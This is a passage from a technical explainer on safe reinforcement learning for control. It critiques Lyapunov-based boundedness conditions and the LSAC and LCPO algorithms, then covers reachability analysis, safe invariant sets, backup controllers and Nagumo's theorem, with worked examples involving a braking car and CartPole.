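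### Noise that never quite dies out

Step N must exist, so from some step on the probability of being in the edge set has to be exactly zero. Many ordinary models of noise rule this out. Let the state follow

s_{t+1} = 0.5s_t + w_t,

where w_t is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the long run the state varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.0115, so the threshold η = 1 is more than 80 standard deviations away. No one would ever see the system there. But a normal distribution gives every interval some probability, so N is infinite and (3) fails for every choice of L and α₃.

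Bounded noise causes no such trouble if it is small enough. If |w_t| never exceeds 0.4, a state that starts at 8 satisfies

|s_t| ≤ 0.8 + 7.2/2^t,

which is below 1 from step 6 on. N is then at most 5.

The condition can fail even when a system usually recovers quickly. Suppose a system starts with a score of 2, and at each step has an even chance of staying at 2 or dropping to zero for good. With η = 1, it spends two steps in the edge set on average, and its expected total edge cost is 4. It recovers permanently with probability 1, and its expected score falls below η after two steps, so it has UUB in Tian's sense. But the chance that it is still in the edge set after t steps is 1/2^t, which is never zero. N is therefore infinite, both sides of (3) tend to zero, and the strict inequality fails.

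A weaker condition, that the infinite sum of expected edge costs stays below ℓ₀/α₃, would cover this case. The ceiling on the expected score then follows as before. With probability one, each run also visits the edge set only finitely often, because infinitely many visits with an edge cost of at least η each would make the total infinite. However, the weaker condition does not guarantee a single step N that works for all runs. The normally distributed noise above still fails this condition, because its edge cost is tiny but constant in the long run, so the sum is infinite. Such systems need guarantees that hold for a limited time or with a stated probability.

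The same requirement makes the theorem hard to apply to data. Han and colleagues set out to establish UUB solely from data, without a model. Data can show when the system last visited the edge set in the recorded runs, but N concerns all possible runs and all later steps. If 1,000 independent runs show no visit after step 3, the chance of a later visit is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but the theorem requires it to be zero. And if each run stopped after 200 steps, the data don't cover any later steps.

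A test on finished runs can also be misleading because any record that starts in the edge set and stops in the inner set satisfies the telescoped inequality for a small enough α₃. The jumping state's record satisfies it if the record stops at 0.5, one step before the state jumps back out. The data count as evidence of UUB only if something else rules out later returns, such as a known limit on how far the state can move in one step from the inner set.

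### The value function as L

Han and colleagues propose the value function as a candidate for L, and for one of their algorithms they used it in four of five tasks. The value function V(s) is the expected total of all future scores from state s, with later scores discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = E[c_π(s₀) + γc_π(s₁) + γ²c_π(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

It is a natural choice because it looks ahead, as the raw score does not. Without discounting, and if the total is finite, V falls by exactly c_π(s) on average at each step, since the current score is the part of the total that drops out. With discounting, the average change is

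E[V(s′)] − V(s) = −c_π(s) + (1 − γ)E[V(s′)],

so V still falls wherever the current score outweighs the correction term.

The lower half of condition (2) holds with α₁ = 1, because V includes the current score. The upper half fails at any state where the score is zero now but positive later, because V is sensitive to future danger, which is also what makes it attractive. The car that rolls towards the wall at 2 m/s from 12 m away is in such a state. With one step per second, its score is 0 at the start, 0 after one second and 2 after two. For γ = 0.9, V is at least 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, whereas (2) requires V ≤ α₂ × 0 = 0 for any choice of α₂.

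The gap has a simple repair. The proof uses the upper bound only for starting states in the edge set, where the score is at least η. So it is enough to require (2) there. If no score exceeds C, then V is at most C/(1 − γ), and

α₂ = C/((1 − γ)η)

always works. This value can be very large. For the car with C = 10, η = 5 and γ = 0.9, it is 20. With b = 7 and α₃ = 1, the ceiling would be 145, for a score that cannot exceed 10. A sharper α₂ requires knowledge of how V compares with c_π across the edge set. Tian notes that for L = c both constants equal 1, while for the value function it may take an optimisation to determine them.

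### Boundedness and the constrained problem

Han and colleagues want to find the policy that performs its task best while keeping the expected score at or below d at every step. They describe guaranteeing UUB as equivalent to this problem, but the theorem supports only one direction, that the policy keeps the expected score within the limit if (2) and (3) hold and d is at least α₂b/α₃ + η.

UUB without the ceiling would not be enough to keep the system within the limit. With b = 8 and d = 10, the run that goes from 8 to 12 and then below 1 breaks the limit at step 1, even though it later settles below η as UUB requires.

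Conversely, a policy can respect the limit without having UUB for the chosen η. Suppose d = 8, η = 5, and the score alternates between 6 and 3 forever. The limit holds at every step, but the system returns to the edge set every second step, so N is infinite.

The theorem as stated does not cover this policy at any other threshold. For η up to 3 the system never leaves the edge set, and for η between 3 and 6 it keeps returning. Above 6 it never enters the edge set, and (3) fails because it requires the total edge cost to be strictly less than the initial edge value, and both are zero. If (3) used ≤ instead of <, it would hold for every α₃, however large. The ceiling could then be arbitrarily close to η, so a threshold such as η = 6.5 would be enough to confirm the limit of 8.

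The difference affects the search for a good controller. Tasks often reward a system for working close to its limit, as when a robot arm moves faster the less clearance it keeps. The best policy within the limit may then stay just below d throughout the task. A search limited to policies that satisfy the theorem would exclude that policy and select one that drops below η and stays there.

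## How were controllers trained with the edge set, and how well did they do?

Condition (3) is a test for a finished policy. Han and colleagues built two algorithms to train policies that pass it. LSAC reuses old data, while LCPO collects fresh data for every update.

### LSAC: learning from stored data

LSAC (Lyapunov-based soft actor-critic) extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method from 2018. In SAC, one neural network, the actor, is the policy. Another, the critic, estimates Q(s, a), the future reward after taking action a in state s. The actor learns to prefer actions with high Q while staying random enough to keep exploring. A replay buffer stores transitions (state, action, reward and next state) so the algorithm can learn from them repeatedly.

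LSAC adds a second critic for L, a second buffer for the edge set, and a multiplier λ that weighs safety against reward. Training repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and store every transition along with its danger score. The second buffer keeps the transitions of each run up to its last visit to the edge set, which are the steps that (3) averages over.
2. Draw a batch of transitions from each buffer.
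3. Update both critics. The target for L is either the score itself or, if L is a value function, the score plus γ times the estimate of L at the next state.
4. Change the actor so as to raise Q on the first batch and reduce the violation of (3) on the second, with λ as the weight of the violation.
5. Raise λ if the second batch violates (3), and otherwise lower it, though never below zero.

The second buffer differs from the one in Tian's earlier thesis, which stores only transitions that begin in the edge set and so leaves out jumps from the inner set to the edge set. For the jumping state from the previous sections, with L = c and α₃ = 0.4, all the transitions in Tian's buffer satisfy the decrease condition, because the score halves each time. A buffer that covers the whole run from 8 also includes the returns to the edge set. By the third return, the edge costs add up to about 21.6, and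 0.4 × 21.6 is more than the initial edge value of 8, so the run violates (3) and λ rises.

A new policy may take a while to reach dangerous states. The simulated runner HalfCheetah, for example, has to learn to run before it can run too fast. Tian therefore keeps λ at zero until the edge buffer holds enough transitions, so the safety term does not affect the actor until then.

Replayed data also limit what the actor can learn. The next state s′ in a stored transition is fixed, so the actor can change only the action it would take there. The L critic must therefore distinguish dangerous actions at s′ from safe ones. A value function does this because actions affect later scores. But Tian's settings for one task, Point-Circle, use the score itself as L. This works only if the simulator computes the score after the move, because a score that depended only on the current position would be the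 same for every action.

For runs that start in the inner set, the terms in L cancel along the run, as they did in the proof, and (3) reduces to a violation of α₃ times the total edge cost. Apart from critic errors and outdated samples, LSAC then acts much like a method that allows a total edge cost of zero. This is a reasonable training goal, even though the theorem does not cover these runs.

### LCPO: small steps with fresh data

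LCPO follows constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a 2017 method that limits a cumulative cost. LCPO replaces that limit with condition (3). Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect a fresh batch of data.
2. Estimate how a small change to the policy would affect the reward and condition (3), using a straight-line approximation for each.
3. Among the policies close to the current one, choose the one with the highest predicted reward that satisfies the approximate condition.
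4. If no nearby policy satisfies it, take a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces the violation.

Suppose the current policy violates (3) by 0.5 and one permitted step can reduce the violation by at most 0.2. Two recovery steps reduce the violation to 0.3 and then 0.1. A permitted step can then reduce it to zero, so the algorithm can consider reward again.

The straight-line approximation is accurate only near the current policy, so an update may satisfy the approximate condition and still violate the true one. Smaller steps reduce this error but slow training. Tian compares LCPO only with CPO because both train slowly, needing large batches and more simulated steps than methods like LSAC.

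### The five tasks

All five tasks are simulations. The table gives the limits and constraint functions from Tian's account, where x, v and z are absolute values. The last column gives the score of a state exactly at the limit, computed from the formula.

| Task | Goal | Limit | Constraint function | Score at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | balance a pole on a cart and bring the cart to 6 m | position x below 4 m | max(x − 3.2, 0)²/5 | 0.128 |
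| Point-Circle | move a point around a circle of radius 15 m | position x below 3 m | max(x − 2.4, 0) | 0.6 |
| Ant | make a four-legged robot run fast | speed v below 3 | max(v − 2.7, 0)² | 0.09 |
| HalfCheetah | make a two-legged robot run fast | speed v below 3 | max(v − 2.7, 0)² | 0.09 |
| Quadrotor | make a drone follow a moving target | height z below 0.5 | 100 × max(z − 0.4, 0) | 10 |

(Tian's formula for the drone has x in place of z, although the text describes a limit on height.)

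In each task, the score starts to rise at 80% or 90% of the limit, which gives the controller some warning. Pursuing the goal also moves the system towards danger. In CartPole, the target position is 2 m beyond the limit, so a controller that only maximizes reward will break the constraint, and the best safe controller will probably stay close to the border.

Han and colleagues do not report the value of η, which determines where the edge set begins. It must be positive, because the scores are never negative and with η = 0 every state would satisfy c_π ≥ η and belong to the edge set. If η equals the score in the last column, the border of the inner set is at the stated limit.

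The theorem requires a smaller η than that. The safety limit d must be greater than 2η, so if d is the score at the stated limit, η must be below 0.064 in CartPole. The edge set then begins before the cart reaches about 3.77 m. In Point-Circle, η must be below 0.3 and the edge set begins before 2.7 m. Tian sets d to zero, so no positive η satisfies the theorem's condition.

### Results in training

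Han and colleagues trained LSAC 10 times, each with a different random seed, and compared it with SAC, which ignores the constraint, and SSAC, which adds a multiplier that penalises the discounted total of future danger scores. They also compared LCPO with CPO over 5 seeds. They conclude that their methods maintain safety better than the alternatives, but they present the results only as curves, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to determine.

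Tian describes similar experiments in words. LSAC kept an episode's total danger score close to zero in all the continuous control tasks, with little variation. SSAC also became safe on Ant and Point-Circle but found no safe policy in CartPole, where LSAC also earned a higher reward.

Tian tested CPO with cost thresholds of 0, 1 and 10. On HalfCheetah, CPO either found no safe policy or became safe only after more than 500,000 steps, while LCPO stayed steady throughout training. On Ant, both methods became safe, which Tian attributes to a fairly loose constraint. The evidence for LCPO's advantage is therefore much stronger on HalfCheetah than on Ant.

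The experiments also used too few seeds to show that training reliably produces a safe controller, though they can show a large difference between methods. Even if all 10 LSAC runs on a task ended safely, a true failure rate of up to about 26% would be consistent with that result at the 95% level. For 5 runs, the figure is about 45%.

The total danger score is also an imperfect measure of safety. In HalfCheetah, one step at a speed of 3 adds 0.09 to the total, the same as nine steps at 2.8, a speed within the limit. A total below 0.09 means that the robot never exceeded the limit during that episode, but a higher total doesn't prove that it did.

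Comparing LSAC with LPPO, another of Tian's algorithms, comes closest to testing whether it helps to apply the decrease condition only in the edge set. LSAC does this, while LPPO applies the condition to every state. LSAC had equal or lower danger scores and equal or higher reward, which fits the argument that a controller should be free to pursue its task where danger is low. But LPPO builds on a different learning method, proximal policy optimisation, which could account for some of the difference. A cleaner test would run LSAC twice, once with the condition only in the edge set and once with it everywhere.

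### Recovery and smaller inner sets

Han and colleagues also tested whether trained controllers recover from disturbances, running 500 episodes at each disturbance level. The caption for the CartPole results describes the disturbance as a force, but the axis shows initial positions from 4.0 to 5.0 m. If the axis is right, the cart starts at or beyond the limit and the controller has to bring it back, which would directly test recovery from the edge set. These results are also reported only as curves.

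Tian does give numbers for a related algorithm, LAC, in a test where a sudden force hits the cart. The controller itself can push with at most 20 N. The table shows how often the pole fell, with 500 trials per entry:

| Sudden force | LAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 27.6% | 62.8% |
| 95 N | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| 90 N | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| 85 N | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| 80 N | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The difference is large, and with no falls in 500 trials, the true fall rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. But LAC has no edge set and requires L to decrease on average over all visited states, so the table supports using a Lyapunov condition in training but doesn't test the division of states.

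In another experiment, the researchers shrank the safe region in CartPole by moving the limit from 4 m to 3, 2, 1 and 0. LSAC earned less reward as the region shrank but stayed safe until the limit reached 0. At that point only the origin was safe, and the pole fell almost immediately. Tian concludes that LSAC may fail when the constraint is too strong. At a limit of 0, any controller would fail, however it was trained, because it has to move the cart away from the origin to correct a tilt.

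### Safety during learning

According to a remark in the 2020 preprint, LSAC assures safety only at the end of training. The preprint's abstract contains a stronger claim, that the method guarantees UUB "both at convergence and during learning", and the 2021 journal version repeats it. The remark describes LSAC better, since λ rises only after the data already contain violations.

The claim fits LCPO somewhat better, because LCPO applies the condition at every update. But some policies during training violate the condition and have no acceptable neighbour, so LCPO needs a recovery step. It also relies on a limited sample of runs and a straight-line approximation. Neither algorithm therefore guarantees that every policy it tries during training will be safe. Tian's observation that LSAC's danger scores stayed near zero throughout training is encouraging, but it comes from simulation, where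 crashes do no damage.

Neither algorithm proves that the final policy satisfies the theorem. The L critic is a neural network fitted to data, and the training steps don't check condition (2) across the states. Tian warns that if α₃ is small, errors in L can hide the required decrease. For HalfCheetah at its speed limit, α₃ = 0.1 requires a decrease of only 0.009, so an error of 0.01 in L would be enough to hide it.

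### Later work

The experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and compare LSAC and LCPO with methods from 2017 to 2019. The most relevant replication is of LAC, which the same group published in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee* (2020). In *Stability guarantees for learning based effort control in rigid robotics manipulators*, Staa (2024) set out to apply LAC to a robot arm, but switched to a reproduction study after finding undocumented details and discrepancies in the published settings.

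Staa rebuilt the algorithms and broadly confirmed the original findings. The results depended strongly on α₃, network design and training length. A value of α₃ that tightened the stability condition improved performance but lengthened training. The replication gives some support to LSAC, which shares LAC's Lyapunov critic and multiplier, but it did not test the edge buffer. It was also not fully independent, since Wei Pan, a co-author of the original work, was Staa's first supervisor.

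LSAC uses a single condition for both safety and stability. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (2023) instead uses barrier constraints for safety and a Lyapunov constraint for stability, both built from stored data. A backup controller takes over if the learned controller cannot satisfy both. LSAC has no backup controller while the system is running, because λ only affects training.

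Finding a suitable L also remains difficult. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that no systematic method exists for nonlinear systems in general. The value function accounts for future states, but Tian notes that it is harder to estimate than the raw score. Kushwaha and Biron's 2026 review still lists the validity of learned Lyapunov functions as an open problem, because neural networks only approximate them and controllers in use may encounter states that differ from those in training.

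## Why can a state below the threshold already be lost?

The danger score in CartPole ignores speed, as the car's does, so a state can score zero when a crash is already certain.

Suppose the car is 30 m from the wall and approaching at 20 m/s. Its score is zero. Braking at 5 m/s² from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10, which is 40 m in this case. The car therefore hits the wall even if it brakes fully from the start:

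| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 15 | 0 |
| 1.55 | 5 | 12.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The score stays at zero for the first 1.17 s. The car enters the edge set only 0.45 s before impact.

The score is zero everywhere beyond 10 m, so the starting state is in the inner set for any positive threshold η, however low.

### The distance needed to stop

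To stay at least 5 m from the wall, an approaching car needs room to stop before the 5 m line:

distance ≥ 5 + v²/10.

A car that is parked or moving away only has to be at least 5 m from the wall. (With exact equality, the car stops on the line itself, which counts as safe here to keep the formulas simple.)

| Speed towards the wall (m/s) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 15 |
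| 15 | 27.5 |
| 20 | 45 |
| 30 | 95 |

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) derives the same kind of curve for a vehicle with a maximum acceleration of 1. At distance D from an obstacle, the vehicle's highest safe approach speed is √(2D).

If the car could never exceed 20 m/s, a designer could move the threshold out to 45 m, and every car beyond it could then stop before the 5 m line. But a threshold on distance alone has to be set for a car at top speed, so the new inner set would exclude even a car parked at 20 m. And a car at 46 m moving at 20 m/s would still leave the set almost immediately.

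### Safe, irrecoverable and violating states

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, divide states into three classes. With "stay at least 5 m from the wall" as the constraint, the classes for an approaching car are:

| Class | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| safe | some control satisfies the constraint for ever | at least 5 + v²/10 |
| irrecoverable | the constraint holds now, but every control leads to a violation | from 5 up to 5 + v²/10 |
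| violating | the constraint fails now | below 5 |

The inner set consists of the first two classes, except for states exactly on the 5 m line. When the violation is a crash, roboticists call an irrecoverable state an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* defines this as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the robot does.

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) use the same division in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* and point out that the designer specifies only the violating states. The equations of motion then determine which of the remaining states are safe and which are irrecoverable. Better brakes would make some irrecoverable states safe without changing the constraint.

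The safe class is the largest safe set. It exists because if two controlled invariant sets meet the constraint, so does their union, and a controller can keep the system in the union by using the control for whichever set the state is in. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) defines the largest safe set as the union of all controlled invariant sets that meet the constraint.

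No policy can guarantee safety from a state outside the largest controlled invariant set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves this by contradiction. If a policy could keep the system safe forever from such a state, the states it could visit would form another controlled invariant set. Combining the two sets would give a controlled invariant set larger than the largest one, which is impossible.

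The definition of UUB that Han and colleagues use covers every start with a score of at most b, including irrecoverable ones such as the car at 30 m and 20 m/s. If a crash ends the run with the score stuck at 10, no policy can satisfy the definition for η = 5. Their theorem can still apply when the starting distribution ρ excludes every state from which a crash is certain, but the score doesn't identify those states.

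How far ahead a controller must look depends on how long an irrecoverable state can go without a violation. Thomas and colleagues note that for a car, this is at most the time it takes to stop completely. At 20 m/s, that is 4 s. They assume that a limit like this exists for the whole system, as do Tan and colleagues. A car with no top speed has no single limit, since doubling the speed doubles the stopping time.

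### The worst score still to come

Reachability analysis, the study of which states a system can reach or avoid, replaces the current score with the worst future score under the best control:

V_R(s) = min over policies of [ max over t ≥ 0 of c(s_t) ], with s₀ = s.

This reachability value function differs from the value function that Han and colleagues propose as L, which adds up discounted scores.

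For the approaching car, full braking is the best control, so V_R is the score where the car would stop. That gives 10 − distance + v²/10, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 10.

| Distance (m) | Speed towards the wall (m/s) | c | V_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 46 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

In discrete time, V_R satisfies a recursion:

V_R(s) = max{ c(s), min over a of V_R(f(s, a)) }.

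The worst score from now on is the larger of the current score and the worst later score after the best next action. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the same recursion for a safety reserve h, but swaps minimum and maximum because larger values of h are safer.

The recursion shows why the sublevel set V_R ≤ η is controlled invariant. If V_R(s) ≤ η, then the current score is at most η and the best action leads to a next state with V_R ≤ η. The same argument applies at every later step. This works for every threshold, so a single function gives the largest safe set for each η. For η = 5 the condition is distance ≥ 5 + v²/10, and for η = 2 it is distance ≥ 8 + v²/10.

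The recursion also has other solutions. For the car, the constant function 10 satisfies it because no score exceeds 10. To find V_R, one can start with c and apply the recursion repeatedly, which extends the look-ahead by one step each time. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that learned versions add a discount factor because the recursion does not necessarily bring different starting guesses closer together.

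### Disturbances

A real car may brake less well than expected. To account for this, let a disturbance w respond to each action in the most harmful way:

V_R(s) = max{ c(s), min over a of [ max over w of V_R(f(s, a, w)) ] }.

Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe this as a game between two players. In their example, each player controls an aircraft, and the second aircraft might come within five miles of the first. The second pilot need not be hostile, but planning against the worst manoeuvre also covers all the others.

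If ice can reduce the car's braking to 3 m/s², the stopping condition becomes distance ≥ 5 + v²/6. At 20 m/s the car then needs about 72 m instead of 45 m.

Bansal and colleagues also distinguish a violation at one time from a violation at any time up to then. Suppose the car is 6 m from the wall and approaching at 4 m/s on a dry road. It crosses the 5 m line and stops at 4.4 m. If it keeps accelerating backwards, it is 8 m from the wall at 2 s. A calculation that checked only the state at 2 s would miss the violation.

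If disturbances are strong enough, the largest safe set can be empty. Das and Yorke (2018), in *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control*, study a toy economy whose growth rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, must stay at or above 0.5. Each year the economy undergoes a disturbance of up to 0.05, followed by a smaller control. A safe set exists if the control can be as large as 0.04, but not if its limit is below about 0.0357.

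In random systems, the largest safe set can also be empty. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) defines a state as potentially unsafe if every action has some probability, however small, of leading to an unsafe next state. Under this definition, normally distributed noise would make every state potentially unsafe.

### Shrinking a set by hand

For a single threshold, a simpler procedure removes states instead of calculating values:

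1. Start with all states that meet the constraint.
2. Remove every state from which no action leads to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

In a simplified version of the car example, speed is 0, 5, 10 or 15 m/s and distance is a multiple of 2.5 m. Each second, the car brakes fully, holds its speed or accelerates fully, without exceeding 15 m/s or reversing. In one second of braking, it travels 12.5 m from 15 m/s, 7.5 m from 10 m/s and 2.5 m from 5 m/s, so its distance always stays a multiple of 2.5 m.

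Each number in the next table is the round that removes the state. A dash marks a state that remains.

| Speed (m/s) | 5 m | 7.5 m | 10 m | 12.5 m | 15 m | 17.5 m | 20 m | 22.5 m | 25 m | 27.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | – |

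Round 1 removes the nine states from which the car passes the 5 m line within a second even under full braking. Round 2 removes four more and round 3 removes one. Round 4 changes nothing, so the procedure stops with 26 of the 40 states left. The shortest remaining distances at the four speeds are 5, 7.5, 15 and 27.5 m, which match the formula 5 + v²/10.

The state removed in round 3 is 25 m away at 15 m/s. Under full braking, the distance falls to 12.5 m, then 5 m, then 2.5 m, so the violation comes at the third step. Applying the recursion repeatedly gives this state the values 0, 0, 5 and 7.5, and only the last exceeds η = 5. Tan and colleagues call a state k-irrecoverable if a violation within k steps is certain, and the number in the table is the smallest such k.

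Bertsekas (1972) studied this procedure in *Infinite time reachability of state-space regions by using feedback control*, which asks when feedback can keep an uncertain system in a given region for ever. Each round removes more states, and the set of states from which the system can stay in the region for n steps shrinks as n grows. The shrinking must stop on a finite grid, where there are only finitely many states to remove, but it may go on for ever when states are continuous. For example, if a state s doubles at every step and must satisfy |s| ≤ 1, the rounds leave |s| ≤ 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and stopping at any round leaves irrecoverable states in the set, because the true safe set contains only zero.

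Using a grid can also rule out safe states. A cell usually contains many states, and the procedure keeps it only if a single action takes all of them to cells it keeps. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt et al., 2024) gives the extreme example of a system that circles an obstacle at a constant radius. Every state outside the obstacle is safe, but the procedure removes all of them on a grid with cells of side 1. If the grid divides the states by angle and radius instead, the cell borders line up with the motion, and the procedure removes only the cells that touch the obstacle.

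### The cost of a grid

With 100 grid points per variable, the car's two variables require 10,000 points. Six variables require a trillion, and twelve require 10²⁴. The number of calculations grows at least as fast as the number of points.

*Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) says that grid methods are usually limited to fewer than four variables. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) says that problems become intractable at about five. Faster computers help only a little, since at this resolution adding one variable requires a hundredfold increase in speed and memory.

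Some systems, though not most, split neatly into parts. If six variables form two independent groups of three, two grids of a million points can replace one of a trillion. Chen and Tomlin reconstruct the exact solution from such parts. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (Chen, Herbert and Tomlin, 2016) extends the idea to a wider class of systems and applies it to a six-variable model of an acrobatic quadrotor.

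### Settling for a smaller set

Engineers instead use smaller proven sets called inner approximations, which exclude some safe states but contain no irrecoverable ones. An outer approximation may contain irrecoverable states, so it cannot guarantee safety.

A Lyapunov function is one source of inner approximations. Hobbs and colleagues consider a damped spring whose position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. Under a fixed controller, the function

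V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

never rises, so the ellipse V ≤ 1, which fits inside the permitted square, is invariant. It covers about 69% of the square. Some of the remaining states are safe too, but this function doesn't prove it.

Kaynama and colleagues build their approximation from many ellipsoids, for linear systems with bounded disturbances. The amount of computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables, so doubling that number multiplies the computation by about eight. They applied the method to a quadrotor with twelve variables, limited motor power and unknown wind. The restriction to linear systems is serious, though, because many machines behave linearly only near a chosen operating point.

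### Certifying a state with a backup controller

A controller may only need to check the states that the system is about to enter, rather than map the whole safe set. Hobbs and colleagues do this with a backup controller, which carries out one fixed escape manoeuvre, and a backup set, a small set of states in which the system can certainly stay safe. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking and the backup set contains all parked positions at least 5 m from the wall.

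To check a state, the computer simulates the escape manoeuvre from it. The state passes if the simulated trajectory satisfies the constraint throughout and ends in the backup set. If the car starts 30 m from the wall at 15 m/s, it stops after 3 s, 7.5 m from the wall, so the state passes. If it starts at the same distance at 20 m/s, it hits the wall, so the state fails.

A few seconds of simulation can prove that a state is safe indefinitely, because the system can stay in the backup set once it gets there. The states that pass this test also form a controlled invariant set, because from any state along the manoeuvre, the system can safely reach the backup set by completing it.

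Vehicles that can't stop need other backup sets. Hobbs and colleagues mention circular holding patterns for aeroplanes and safe orbits for spacecraft. They also describe how an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

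For the car facing a wall, the braking test finds the whole largest safe set, because no other manoeuvre keeps the car farther from the wall. In general, the test finds only part of that set. If the obstacle were a parked lorry, a car 30 m away and moving at 20 m/s could not stop in time but might steer around it. The braking test would reject this state even though it may be safe. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (2014) notes that requiring robots to be able to escape by braking is more conservative than allowing any escape.

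One remedy is to search for a suitable manoeuvre each time. Schoellig and colleagues describe predictive safety filters that plan a short safe trajectory and so avoid constructing a large safe set. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) certifies safety with a sequence of actions that ends in a known controlled invariant set, and notes that slowing down provides such a sequence for many robots.

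The result also depends on how long the simulation runs. If the computer simulates only 2 s of braking from 30 m and 15 m/s, the car is still moving at 5 m/s, 10 m from the wall. It hasn't reached a parked position, so the state fails. A car at 5 m/s needs only 7.5 m, so the state would pass the shorter simulation if the backup set were enlarged to include such moving states. Longer simulations certify more states, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions may become less accurate further ahead. They add that checking a trajectory only at separate moments doesn't strictly rule out a violation in between.

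The certificate also depends on the accuracy of the model. The car at 30 m and 15 m/s passes the test if its brakes deliver 5 m/s². On ice, where they deliver 3 m/s², it would need 37.5 m to stop and would hit the wall at about 6.7 m/s.

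## What shapes can a safe invariant region have?

Engineers often approximate the largest safe set from the inside with a simple shape, such as an ellipse or a box, and then check whether that shape is invariant. A continuous trajectory can leave a set only through its boundary, so they can check the direction of motion there instead of simulating every trajectory.

### The test at the boundary

The mathematician Mitio Nagumo published the exact condition in 1942. It uses the tangent cone T_K(x) of a set K at a boundary state x, which contains the directions that point into K or along its edge. More precisely, a direction v belongs to T_K(x) if dist(x + δv, K)/δ comes arbitrarily close to zero as the step δ shrinks. For a closed set K and a system ẋ = f(x) with unique trajectories, Nagumo's theorem states that K is forward invariant if and only if

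f(x) ∈ T_K(x) at every boundary state x.

Reynaud, Maghenem and colleagues (2025), in *Nagumo Theorem For Constrained Differential Inclusions*, point out that the condition alone guarantees only that at least one trajectory from each state stays in K. If solutions are not unique, others may leave. For example, ẋ = 3x^(2/3) satisfies the condition on the set x ≤ 0 because the velocity at x = 0 is zero. A state that starts at 0 may stay there forever, but x = t³ also solves the equation, and that trajectory leaves the set at once.

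If K is the set h ≥ 0 and the gradient ∇h is not zero on its boundary, the condition becomes

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

With h = η − c, this means that the danger score must not be rising at any state where it equals the threshold.

The car's inner set fails this test because on its border, 5 m from the wall, h = distance − 5 falls at the car's approach speed, which braking cannot change instantly. The car's largest safe set, with h = distance − 5 − v²/10, passes. Under full braking, distance and v²/10 both fall at rate v, so h stays constant and a car on the boundary moves along it.

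The gradient form of Nagumo's condition can give a wrong answer where the gradient is zero. Let h = x³ and let the state move at the constant velocity −1. The set h ≥ 0 is x ≥ 0. At x = 0 the gradient 3x² is zero, so its product with the velocity is also zero. This satisfies the gradient form, yet the state leaves the set. Nagumo's original condition gives the right answer, because the velocity points out of the set. The gradient form also gives the right answer with h = x, which describes the same set. For this reason, *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (2023) requires zero to be a "regular value" of h, which means the gradient is non-zero wherever h = 0.

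Squared danger scores have this defect at a threshold of zero. In the HalfCheetah task described earlier, the score is max(v − 2.7, 0)². Its slope is zero at v = 2.7, so the test passes even if the robot is accelerating past that speed. At a threshold of 0.09, the slope is 0.6 and the test works.

A set can also be invariant with no margin for disturbance. Livesay (2025), in *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones*, considers a state that circles the origin, with ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁. The unit disc is invariant, but any constant push in the x₁ direction, however weak, destroys the invariance. With a push of 0.1, the state that starts at (0, 1) reaches a distance of 1.2 from the origin. Under ẋ = −x, by contrast, the same disc remains invariant for any push of size up to 1. The car's largest safe set resembles the first case, since slightly weaker brakes would let a car on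 its boundary leave the set.

*A Novel Unified Approach to Invariance in Control* (Horváth, Song and Terlaky, 2014) notes that the theorem does not hold in discrete time. If the circling state instead moves in straight steps of 0.1 times its velocity, each step from the unit circle follows the tangent and ends outside the disc. After 100 steps, the state is about 1.64 from the origin.

### Corners

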